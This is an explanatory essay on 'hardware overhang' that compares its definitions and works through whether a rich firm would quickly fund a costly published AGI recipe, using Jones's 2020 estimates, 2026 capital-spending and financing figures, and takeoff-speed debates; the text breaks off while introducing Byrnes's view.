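# Hardware overhang: would a rich firm quickly build an AGI that needs a great deal of hardware?

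## What "hardware overhang" means

A hardware overhang, or compute overhang, exists when far more computing hardware is available, or could quickly become available, than artificial intelligence (AI) projects are using. The term comes from AI forecasting. An overhang would affect what happens after somebody works out how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do about the full range of human cognitive work.

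Suppose a research group publishes a method that would yield an AGI. The method specifies the system's architecture, data and training procedure, so anyone with the necessary resources could follow it. The main requirement is $50 billion of computer chips. A handful of technology firms can afford that, but none has yet bought the chips for this purpose. Would one of them now do so, and how soon would the AGI exist? Andy Jones argued in a 2020 post that large firms could close a gap of this kind quickly. Whether this case counts as a hardware overhang depends on which of several meanings a writer gives the term.

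### Training, running and scaling

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which use a long list of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters once, using a large body of data. Inference is each later use of the trained system. Both consist of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is measured in total FLOP, and hardware speed in FLOP per second.

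Suppose a chip costs $25,000 and does 10¹⁵ useful floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Then $50 billion buys two million chips, which together do 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. In ten million seconds, a little under four months, they complete 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A firm with half as many chips could reach the same total in twice the time, so the cost of the chips needed for a computation depends on how soon it must finish.

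For language models, the systems that produce text, two rules of thumb link these quantities to the size of the model. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Then:

- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP
- compute for each token of output ≈ 2 × N FLOP

Scaling laws are regularities in how a model's error falls as its makers add parameters, data and compute. A common form is L = L₀ + a / C^b, where L is the error in predicting text, C is training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The exponent b is small, and if it is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the removable error. Developers can use such a curve to estimate the result of a large run from several small ones, which is how someone could put a price on a recipe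 before anyone had followed it. However, the curve predicts error on text, which by itself is little evidence of whether the system could do a scientist's or a manager's job. The $50 billion case is one in which somebody is assumed to have supplied the missing evidence.

### The senses of "overhang"

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has written on AI strategy for the research group AI Impacts, found so little agreement about the term that he advised people to avoid it or define it at each use. His *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that when he asked some friends what it meant, a plurality answered that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He reasonably dismisses that sense as useless because arbitrarily good methods would need very little hardware, so a claim about hardware means nothing unless we know which methods would be used.

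AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term in an older sense, for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when developers finish the software. Owners could then divert that hardware to running the software, and many powerful systems would be running almost as soon as the first. The entry also describes the opposite situation, in which the software arrives before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare.

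Stein-Perlman's own proposed standard definition is instead the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. His later AI Impacts post, *Cruxes for overhang*, widens this slightly to the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. He measures it in orders of magnitude of training compute. On this view, overhang depends on how much compute one laboratory could use, not on the world's total supply of chips.

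*Computing Overhang*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, which often discusses AI, describes a situation in which new algorithms exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. An AGI could then run on a small fraction of the hardware that is easily available. The entry's example, from a 2010 report by a council of advisers to the US president, is a benchmark production-planning problem that became about 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

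A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post proposed splitting the concept into overhang before and after AGI arrives. A pre-AGI overhang exists to the degree that researchers could invent an algorithm sufficient for AGI before training runs reach the largest size attainable at short notice. This could happen because current methods would already suffice at a feasible scale, or because a discoverable insight would make them suffice. The commenter first described a post-AGI overhang as a gap in compute, then corrected this to the gap in intelligence between the first AGI and a better design that AI-assisted research could soon find and that would be trained with the same compute.

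The same facts can count as an overhang under one of these definitions and not under another. In a hypothetical world with ten million AI chips of the kind described above, the largest training run so far used 100,000 of them for four months, or 10²⁷ FLOP. The richest firm could assemble two million within a year, partly by moving chips off other work and partly by buying more. The published recipe is essentially the existing method scaled up twenty times, with convincing evidence that this is enough, so it needs all two million chips for four months. One copy of the finished AGI needs a million chips to work at human speed, because it explores a huge number of lines of reasoning before each step. Within a year of its completion, research done with its help yields a better design that does ten times as much good research for the same 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training.

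| Sense | Quantity in question | Answer in the invented world |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: hardware for many copies | Copies that all existing chips could run | Ten, so hardly any overhang |
| Stein-Perlman: larger training runs | Factor by which the largest run could quickly grow | 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude |
| LessWrong: better use of existing hardware | Gain in efficiency from new algorithms | None |
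| Pre-AGI | Whether a sufficient method came before runs reached their attainable limit | Yes, though the method needs everything up to the limit |
| Post-AGI | Gain from a better design at equal training compute | Tenfold in research output |

It is correct to say that this world has no significant overhang, because its chips could run only ten AGIs, and also correct to say that it has a twentyfold overhang. Dividing the world's ten million chips by the 100,000 in the largest run gives a factor of 100, but that figure doesn't apply to any actual firm, since none could gather all the chips.

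With slightly different numbers, the senses would differ more. If the recipe needed 20 million chips, costing $500 billion, the richest firm could still enlarge the largest run twentyfold, so Stein-Perlman's overhang would be unchanged. But the pre-AGI overhang would disappear, because no attainable run would produce an AGI with that method.

Two of these quantities matter most for the $50 billion question. The first is the overhang for training, which is the factor by which the largest training run could quickly grow if a firm chose to enlarge it. Whether anyone could build the AGI soon depends on how this factor compares with the price of the recipe. The second is the overhang for running, which is the number of copies of the finished system that existing hardware could run at once. This determines what the builder would have afterwards.

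### Late software and early software

The overhang for running is the older idea. Its fullest early statement is *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), a paper for a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich. It replies to an argument that Shulman and Sandberg attribute to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. According to this argument, hardware will keep improving exponentially, and within several decades processing power greater than that of the human brain will be cheap. Programmers will probably produce the software for human-level AI within two decades of that point, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

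The second premise is the weak one, because having cheap hardware doesn't mean knowing how to write the software. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary he posted the day after the talk, Sandberg notes that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. More hardware improved computer chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software often improved them more. He suspects that rare insights and slow experiments create a serial bottleneck that extra staff cannot speed up. He suggests that ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot beat a thousand working for ten.

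Shulman and Sandberg then asked what each view of software implies about the transition itself. In steps, the argument is this:

1. Human-level AI requires sufficient hardware and sufficient software, and one of them will arrive last.
2. The effective intelligence of an AI rises in proportion to the hardware it gets. More hardware may make it faster or more able, or allow more copies of it.
3. If the software comes early, hardware is the last thing missing. Researchers then build the first AI as soon as the biggest machine they can afford is big enough. Little computing power is left over for further copies, and any "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, can go no faster than the growth of the hardware stock.
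4. If the software comes late, hardware has meanwhile improved well past the point of sufficiency. The first AI needs only a small part of what is available, and its makers can at once run many copies, or a much faster or larger version. The transition can be sudden.
5. Optimists about software should therefore expect an early and fairly gradual transition, and pessimists a late and very sharp one. A late but smooth transition is hard to defend coherently.

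A numerical example of the fourth step shows how a delay in software creates the overhang. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, and the software arrives 15 years after the hardware first sufficed, the money that once bought enough hardware to run one AI will buy enough to run 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

Two of the steps are somewhat doubtful. The second assumes that intelligence is proportional to hardware, but the bottleneck Sandberg describes is evidence against that. If ten thousand human researchers achieve little more than a thousand, ten thousand copies of an artificial researcher should run into much the same limit. Running the copies faster would help more than adding copies, because it shortens work that must be done in sequence, but it wouldn't shorten a month-long experiment. So a large overhang for running an AGI makes a sharp transition possible but doesn't guarantee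 one.

The third step assumes that AI projects already spend as much as they can. Sandberg pictures the first AI running on the future equivalent of Google's servers or of Sequoia, an American supercomputer that was still being planned. If projects are spending far less than they could when the recipe appears, the early-software world also has unused spending capacity, which is an overhang for training. The $50 billion case is an example. Its software is early in Shulman and Sandberg's sense because the builders lack hardware, and their argument correctly suggests that copies will be scarce at first if each needs a great deal of hardware. The argument doesn't include an estimate of how quickly a firm would move from the amount of hardware AI projects now use to the amount it could pay for.

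### From Muehlhauser and Salamon to Bostrom

The idea spread under the name "computing overhang". Contributors wrote much of the LessWrong entry in October 2012, and its references include Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom explained the term to general readers in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). They suppose that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult". By the time the software arrived, tremendous amounts of cheap computing power would be available. The software's owners, or the AIs themselves, could copy it across that hardware until there were more AIs than people, some of them perhaps thinking thousands or millions of times faster. This scenario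 covers only the late-software branch of Shulman and Sandberg's argument, not the early-software branch.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses hardware overhang as part of a theory of how fast a human-level AI might become vastly superhuman. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, summarises his claim that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort applied to improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance because, if more chips make the AI more capable and more chips are on sale, its makers can improve it by several orders of magnitude just by buying them.

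Bostrom observes that a program that began on a personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for about a million dollars, while one that began on a supercomputer would be far more expensive to enlarge. He allows that the first human-level machine might come from a big project using costly supercomputers that would be too expensive to scale up, which is one of his reasons for not ruling out a slow transition. His book therefore already treats an AGI that needs a great deal of hardware as an exception to its argument for a fast transition.

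One participant in the reading group doubted that a project would reach human-level AI and only then find plenty of useful hardware available cheaply. Hardware can partly substitute for good software, so the project would surely have been using that hardware already. Another participant replied that a method might fail completely until it suddenly worked, in which case earlier projects would have had no reason to buy the hardware. That is conceivable, but the argument then depends on a sudden jump in method rather than on spare hardware, and that jump needs its own explanation.

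Usage has since shifted towards training. According to a reply to a reader on the AI Impacts blog, "overhang" has also meant that inference takes little compute, but this use seems less common of late. Many recent writers use the term for the growth in training runs that might follow the end of a government-imposed pause.

### Expensive to train or expensive to run

The phrase "an AGI that needs $50 billion of chips" doesn't specify whether the chips are needed to train the AGI or to run it. If a finished copy in the invented world occupied 100 chips instead of a million, the training run would be the same size and cost the same. The overhang for training would still be a factor of 20, and the algorithms would still use hardware no more efficiently in training than the old ones did. But the overhang for running would rise from ten copies to 100,000, of which 20,000 would fit on the cluster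 the builder had just used for training.

Language models so far have been much closer to this second pattern. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processors, the usual chips for AI, and that the finished model could run on about eight. The rules of thumb given earlier show why such a wide gap is normal. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations and each token of output takes about 2 × N, so the compute used for training is enough to generate 3 × D tokens. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is 300 trillion tokens, which a single copy producing ten tokens a second would need about 950,000 years to write.

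The gap also widens as models get larger. The same reader points out that a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. This assumes that developers increase the training data in step with the parameters, so that N and D both triple. If they instead make the system reason at much greater length before each answer, training compute may hardly change while the compute for every useful result multiplies. With enough reasoning per step, even a model that took little compute to train needs a lot to run.

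For the firm with $50 billion to spend, it matters whether the AGI is expensive only to train or expensive to run. If it is expensive only to train, the chips are free for other work after four months. If the chips last four years, training uses up a twelfth of their working life, worth a little over $4 billion, and each additional copy of the AGI ties up $2.5 million of hardware. If the AGI is expensive to run, each copy ties up $25 billion of hardware for as long as it works, so the entire cluster can run only two. It is then unclear whether even one copy would earn enough to justify its hardware.

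The difference also affects people other than the builder. The reply on the AI Impacts blog notes that if a model is cheap to run, a capability that nobody had before a training run could afterwards be available to anyone with the model's weights (its trained parameters), who could run many copies. With the system that needs more hardware, someone who had copied the weights would still need $25 billion of chips to run even one copy.

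## The argument that a rich firm would build it

The argument that one of the firms with $50 billion would buy the chips and build the AGI quickly has six premises. "Recipe" here means the published method.

1. A recipe for AGI exists, and AI projects are using much less hardware than they could.
2. At least one firm can afford the hardware that the recipe needs.
3. A firm that can afford the hardware believes the recipe will work.
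4. That firm can soon get the hardware, and its engineers can soon make a training run of that size work.
5. The finished AGI is worth more than it costs.
6. The firm does better by spending now than by waiting.

If all six premises are true, a firm builds the AGI quickly. Premises 2 to 6 must be true of the same firm. If a rich firm doubts the recipe and a poor laboratory believes it, neither will build the AGI unless the laboratory can persuade the firm or other investors to pay. But one convinced firm is enough, however many others refuse. The cheaper the recipe, the more firms can afford it and might be convinced.

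### What goes wrong without each premise

If AI projects already use nearly all the hardware they could get when the recipe for AGI appears, the builder must take chips away from paying customers or wait for factories to make more. The pace then depends on how fast the world's stock of chips grows. Shulman and Sandberg expected this kind of gradual transition if the software came early.

If the hardware costs more than any firm can pay, no firm can build the AGI until chips get cheaper, methods improve or firms get richer. If the price is eight times too high and halves every two years, the delay is six years.

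If disbelief keeps firms from using the recipe for an AGI, the stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. The AGI then arrives later but more abruptly, as it does when software is late in Shulman and Sandberg's argument.

If chips or engineers are scarce, a firm can commit its money at once and still wait years for a result. If the AGI isn't worth its cost, no firm has a commercial reason to build it, though a government might have a military one. The version that ties up $25 billion of chips for every copy might not be worth its cost. A firm with both the money and the conviction to build an AGI might still wait, perhaps because it expects the same chips to cost half as much in two years.

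Most of these failures barely weaken the claim that somebody will build the AGI eventually. Spare capacity, quick supply and the advantage of acting now affect only the date. The conditions about affordability, belief and value must eventually hold for some builder, but there are decades for that to happen, as long as the recipe stays available and governments don't prevent its use.

Anyone who expects the AGI within months must think that all six premises are true now. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be 26%. They aren't independent, because a convincing demonstration would persuade firms that the recipe works, raise the value they expect from the AGI and make them fear that a rival will build it first. So the chance of a quick build is probably higher than the product of the six separate chances. But a strong case that somebody will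 build the AGI someday provides little evidence that a firm will build it quickly.

### Jones's estimates in 2020

The fullest early version of the argument is *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (Jones 2020), a post published that July, two months after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3. Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, defined an overhang as a period in which people could build "transformative AI" but haven't, because nobody has realised that it is possible. His bar is whether a system is clearly better than humans at a wide range of economic work, which differs somewhat from AGI. He worried that such an overhang already existed, and that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar firms within months.

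Jones argues that a rich firm could afford a model 100 times larger than GPT-3, which had cost an estimated $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Their combined total was about $120 billion a year, which Jones rounds down to $100 billion. Spending $1 billion or more on the larger model would take about 1% of that. As a precedent he cites Waymo, the self-driving car company, which was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that he thought was much further from market.

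Jones also estimated how cheap compute could become, measured in dollars per petaflop/s-day. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by hardware running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. For his high price, he assumed Nvidia V100 chips, which cost $10,000 each and do 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. About 33 of them provide a petaflop per second for $330,000, and spreading that over a year gives roughly $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. For his low price, he assumed a $1,000 consumer graphics card about four times as fast as his figure for the V100. About eight of these cards provide a petaflop per second, which brings the price down to about $25 per petaflop/s-day.

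According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Jones's two prices then imply very different bills:

| Price per petaflop/s-day | GPT-3 | 100 times GPT-3 | 1,000 times GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $3.6 million | $364 million | $3.6 billion |
| $25 | $91,000 | $9.1 million | $91 million |

Jones put the cost of a thousandfold run at $1 billion. That is within this range, but it assumes compute at less than a third of his high price. He didn't expect anyone to get compute at his low price, because if it had been that cheap, somebody would probably have built GPT-3 much sooner. He concluded that technology firms could plausibly fund a run 100 to 1,000 times larger in the very near term. Even at his high price, a thousandfold run would have cost one of the three firms less than a fifth of a year's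 capital expenditure, so his argument that they could afford it holds across the whole range.

Jones listed several other constraints that might limit the project before money did, including some about whether the method would keep working. OpenAI expected its scaling trend to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. Jones suggested that this limit might come from testing on short passages, or that he had misunderstood it, but neither is a strong answer. He thought models were unlikely to handle novel-length passages, because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and, with a simple architecture, part of the computation grows with the square of that length. He was less concerned about data. The amount needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens, and he estimated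 that the world's 130 million books contain more words than that.

Jones's other constraints concern speed. GPT-3 needed about 500 chips for a year, while a run a thousand times larger would need 500,000 working together. Jones guessed that better algorithms could solve the networking problem but admitted that validating them might take longer than months. The chips for GPT-3 came to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a single run a hundred times larger would take roughly a quarter's sales. He accepted that several such projects could exhaust the supply, and that manufacturers would struggle to expand it within months. These constraints are hard to reconcile with his timetable, and they would hinder a firm with unlimited money just as much.

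Jones also considered whether the product would be profitable. Nobody can patent a trained model, so competition between many similar ones could push profits towards zero, but he thought replacing existing human-driven systems would be lucrative enough anyway. He estimated that GPT-3 produced about 500 pages per dollar and that a model scaled up a thousandfold would cost $2 a page, which is still cheap compared with a human writer. The $2 estimate is probably too pessimistic. If data grows with the square root of training compute, the rules of thumb given earlier imply that a model trained with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would cost only about 32 times as much to use, or around six cents a page.

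The list doesn't cover whether a firm should wait. Jones's own prices suggest a reason to wait, because a firm that expected compute to become even ten times cheaper could save most of the cost of a large run by delaying it.

Jones wrote that executives only had to stop thinking of language research as "cutesy blue-sky research" and start thinking about when it would make a profit. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also presents scaling as affordable, describing GPT-3 as expensive by the standards of the field but cheap by those of commercial or military budgets. However, it says the idea that scale is the main route to AGI was so unpopular that few organisations were likely to change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race. When the technology site Slashdot carried an extract from Jones's post, one reader dismissed GPT-3 as a giant glorified auto-correct. Training runs around 100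 times larger did follow, but years later rather than months.

Jones's case differs from the $50 billion case because nobody in 2020 had a recipe for AGI. GPT-3 was evidence that a method improved with scale, but Jones left open what a model a thousand times larger could do. If it clearly outperformed humans in much of the economy, he expected investment to keep rising until the largest models took a substantial share of the world's output. If not, he expected progress to slow to the pace of ordinary hardware improvement. So a firm that funded the larger model would have been paying partly to find out whether the method worked. A firm in the $50 billion case should be easier to convince, because that case assumes the evidence already exists.

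### The budgets of 2026

The capital budgets that Jones used have since grown about tenfold. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the firms' latest plans for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, for a total of $720–740 billion. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

The table compares projects of different sizes with the capital expenditure of one large firm. The last column assumes that the builder has to find all the money within a year.

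| Cost of the project | Against $20 billion a year (2020) | Against $140–220 billion a year (2026) | Who could pay in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% of a year | Under 1% of a year | Any of the four, or a leading AI laboratory, alone |
| $50 billion | 2.5 years | 23–36% of a year | Any of the four by redirecting its budget; Anthropic from cash |
| $100 billion | 5 years | 45–71% of a year | The same firms, mostly with help from lenders or new shareholders |
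| $1 trillion | 50 years | 4.5–7 years | No single firm; probably only a state |

In 2020, a firm could afford a $1 billion project, but it was a serious decision. Amazon now spends that much in less than two days. Much younger companies can afford it too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, founded in 2021, spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

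The $50 billion of chips in the original example would take less than a quarter of Amazon's 2026 capital budget, or about a third of Meta's. In 2020, they would have taken all of one firm's capital expenditure for two and a half years. The second premise is therefore clearly true of that example in 2026, but it was doubtful in 2020.

A firm could get $100 billion by redirecting spending it has already planned, but it would lose whatever that spending would have earned. Amazon would give up nearly half a year's expansion, most of it for a cloud computing business whose revenue rose 39% in the year to the third quarter, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026).

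Adding $100 billion to existing plans is harder, because the firms already spend nearly all the cash their businesses bring in. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish business report, puts the four firms' capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 at $496.7 billion and their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before they pay for lasting assets, at $498 billion. A year earlier they had $144.3 billion left over. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the same months of 2025, but they have since stopped, so they can't free up more cash that way.

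In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than they brought in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Only Microsoft had cash left over, $18.6 billion, and at that rate it would need well over a year to save $100 billion. The firms also have reserves. Meta held $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, according to *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*, but it also had $81 billion of long-term debt.

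### Borrowing and selling shares

An extra $100 billion would therefore have to come largely from outside the firm, and in 2026 several firms raised or planned to raise about that much. Alphabet increased its share offerings to almost $85 billion, and its long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion to $125.1 billion in nine months. Meta announced plans to sell up to $97.5 billion of shares, $60 billion of it gradually. In November Anthropic raised about $107 billion through the largest stock market debut in history and private share sales to firms including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports.

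Lenders can also pay for the chips directly. *Meta's $95 billion AI bet*, in the Financial Express, describes a $63 billion arrangement for Anthropic. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors and banks, buys chips from the manufacturer Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees part of the chips' later value, so it bears some of the loss if they are worth less than expected. Anthropic gets the chips without paying $63 billion upfront. SpaceX, which has expanded from rockets into AI, agreed a similar $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo.

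These arrangements are easier to make for chips than for most research projects because chips have other uses. If the recipe fails, the firm can rent the chips out or use them to serve customers, at least while demand exceeds supply. Anthropic says it has always had more demand than compute, according to Tom's Hardware. A lender to an AGI project would be betting partly on the recipe and partly on the future price of computing, which lenders already bet on.

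### Anthropic and OpenAI

The leading AI laboratories are especially relevant to the argument because they believe in large training runs and have access to money. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, expected the proceeds to raise the total to well over $200 billion. On paper, Anthropic could pay for a $100 billion project outright.

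Anthropic has other bills to pay, however. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, less than the commitments due in the next year. In an earlier version of the figures, Tully counts $630 billion of contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel.

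Commitments on that scale would rule out a large new project for most firms, but Anthropic has committed the money to the hardware that the recipe requires. If a recipe appeared tomorrow, Anthropic could use capacity it has already ordered for the training run, and it would owe the money for most of that capacity either way. It would mainly lose the revenue and research that the capacity would otherwise have produced.

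OpenAI has less money to spare. It had more than $100 billion in liquid funds at the end of September, according to cash.ch's *Presse* (2026), and was aiming for $35 billion of revenue in 2026. Its current funding round had shrunk from a planned $30 billion to $20 billion. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI will use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, while its revenue triples to $105 billion. OpenAI could therefore pay for a $50 billion project from its funds, but only by using money it expects to need by the end of 2027.

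OpenAI's long-term plans are much larger. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI raised its planned compute spending from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, while it projected $278 billion of cash losses. If the planned spending and the projected losses cover the same years, OpenAI expects to pay for most of the compute with customer revenue that it hasn't yet earned.

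### A trillion dollars

Several firms have each already committed to spending nearly $1 trillion. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's disclosure of $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations. Meta has committed about $825 billion. These sums cover many years and many uses, but they show that one firm can plan to spend $1 trillion over enough years if it expects its customers to keep paying.

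Spending that much within a year would be much harder. The four largest spenders together generate about $660 billion of operating cash a year at the 2026 rate, so they couldn't cover the cost even if they pooled all of it. Investors would have to repeat Anthropic's record fundraising nine more times. Jones reached a similar conclusion in 2020, writing that markets weren't really capable of investing on that scale. He added that states might be, since the Apollo programme took a share of America's output equivalent to about $1 trillion. But the United States spread Apollo over more than a decade, so the programme is better evidence that a state could eventually pay for a very expensive AGI than that it would do so quickly.

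Fitzgerald thinks that the four firms will probably spend $1 trillion between them in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. If their operating cash flow grows by 24% again, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, it will reach about $820 billion, and they will need about $180 billion more from reserves, lenders and shareholders. That sum is large but not unprecedented, since Alphabet and Meta set out to raise about as much from shareholders in 2026. SpaceX alone plans to spend $278 billion on data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua, but that is more than three times its spending in 2026, so the plan should be treated with some caution.

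Investors may lose patience before then. The four firms lost nearly $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results, and Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever. Meta had warned a few days earlier that it would need to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" over several years. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that debt markets had become difficult for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. Yet Anthropic sold its shares above the expected price a few weeks later, when the Nasdaq was down more than 11% since early October. Investors were still willing to fund AI, but they had become more selective about which companies' spending they would finance.

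What a firm can afford therefore depends partly on who believes the recipe will work, although the numbered premises treat affordability and belief separately. A chief executive who believes in the recipe can spend $1 billion without persuading anyone outside the firm. To spend an additional $100 billion, the executive also has to convince shareholders and lenders, and to spend $1 trillion in a year, probably a legislature. These groups know less about AI than the firm's researchers do, and they have less reason than the chief executive to trust those researchers. An expensive recipe thus needs better evidence than a cheap one, and outsiders must be able to check it.

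## Whether unused hardware would still be there when the recipe arrives

In 2020 Jones could point to a wide gap between what GPT-3 cost and what a rich firm could pay, because hardly anyone was spending much on language models. The argument's first premise depends on a similar gap existing when a recipe for AGI appears. That is doubtful if weaker AI systems make money beforehand, because their makers will probably spend it on more hardware and close much of the gap.

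### Earnings from weaker systems

This objection comes from *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their makers intend. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy fairly gradually, with world output doubling over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects this mainly because someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse AI will have almost as large an effect.

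If he is right, firms that sell moderately useful systems will earn revenue from them and compete by training better ones. Investors who see this revenue will supply more money, and spending will grow until another dollar of hardware no longer earns back its cost. By the time somebody finds the last improvement AGI requires, the largest training runs will be close to the largest anyone can afford, and few chips will be idle. The AGI might still arrive soon, but as the next model in a series rather than through a sudden hundredfold jump in the size of a training run.

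Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their debate. He accepts that a slightly worse AI will exist, but says its results may not be the ones that persuade a board to invest $100 million in scaling up. He notes that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but those prototypes didn't fly at a slightly lower speed. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, contained little that was new compared with earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go performance.

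Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what chimpanzees imply for AI. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment of a human brain, but they have had almost none of the human effect on the world. Christiano argues that usefulness should improve more smoothly in AI because developers are selecting for it and evolution wasn't. Yudkowsky replies that a small change was enough to get from chimpanzees to humans, so there must be small changes that bring very general abilities, and AI researchers could stumble on one too.

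Investment so far supports Christiano's view. Boards have committed far more than $100 million to systems that fall short of AGI, and Anthropic earned $17 billion from such systems in a single quarter of 2026. But this spending followed the success of language models, so it is weak evidence about a method that nobody can yet sell. Such a method could jump from useless to extremely valuable without attracting much money beforehand.

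### Spending in two forecasting models

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. She then asks when somebody could and would pay for that much. The answer depends on the price of compute, improvements in algorithms and the largest sum anyone will spend on one training run. In her model, that sum rises for some years and later grows only as fast as the economy. In these terms, the overhang for training is the largest sum anyone will spend on a run divided by the most anyone has yet spent.

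Actual spending has risen substantially since 2020. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Steve Newman, who blogs about AI at Second Thoughts, says that developing a leading model costs billions of dollars. The table assumes $3 billion and compares it with Jones's estimate for GPT-3, which includes labour.

| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a leading model | $15 million | $3 billion (assumed) |
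| Capital expenditure of one large firm | $20 billion a year | $140–220 billion a year |
| Capital expenditure divided by model cost | About 1,300 | About 50–70 |

On these figures, the cost of a leading model grew 200-fold in six years, doubling roughly every nine months. The firms' budgets grew far more slowly, so most of the slack that Jones saw has gone. A factor of 50 is still substantial, but it is an upper limit, because a firm could reach it only by spending a full year's capital budget on one model.

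Tom Davidson's January 2023 model of AI takeoff includes a moment he calls "wakeup", when investors become interested, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Compute grows at its existing rate until exciting demonstrations persuade investors to put in more money. Firms can then afford bigger training runs even if each operation costs as much as before. AI also speeds up AI research directly, for example by writing code.

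The slack that remains when a recipe arrives depends on how long ago investors woke up, which for language models was several years ago. Suppose that at wakeup firms could afford runs 1,000 times larger than the largest so far, and that they triple the size of their runs each year. If the recipe arrives two years later, runs can still grow by a factor of about 110. After four years the factor is 12, and after six it is less than 1.4. In this example the first premise would be clearly true soon after wakeup and false within six years, unless hardware became much cheaper or firms much richer in the meantime.

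### A method that needs far less hardware

All of this assumes that the recipe resembles the methods firms are already spending money on. Steven Byrnes, who studies AGI safety using ideas from neuroscience, rejects that assumption in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models will never become AGI, by which he means AI that could, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion of annual revenue without human help. He expects AGI to come from a different learning algorithm that works more like the human brain.

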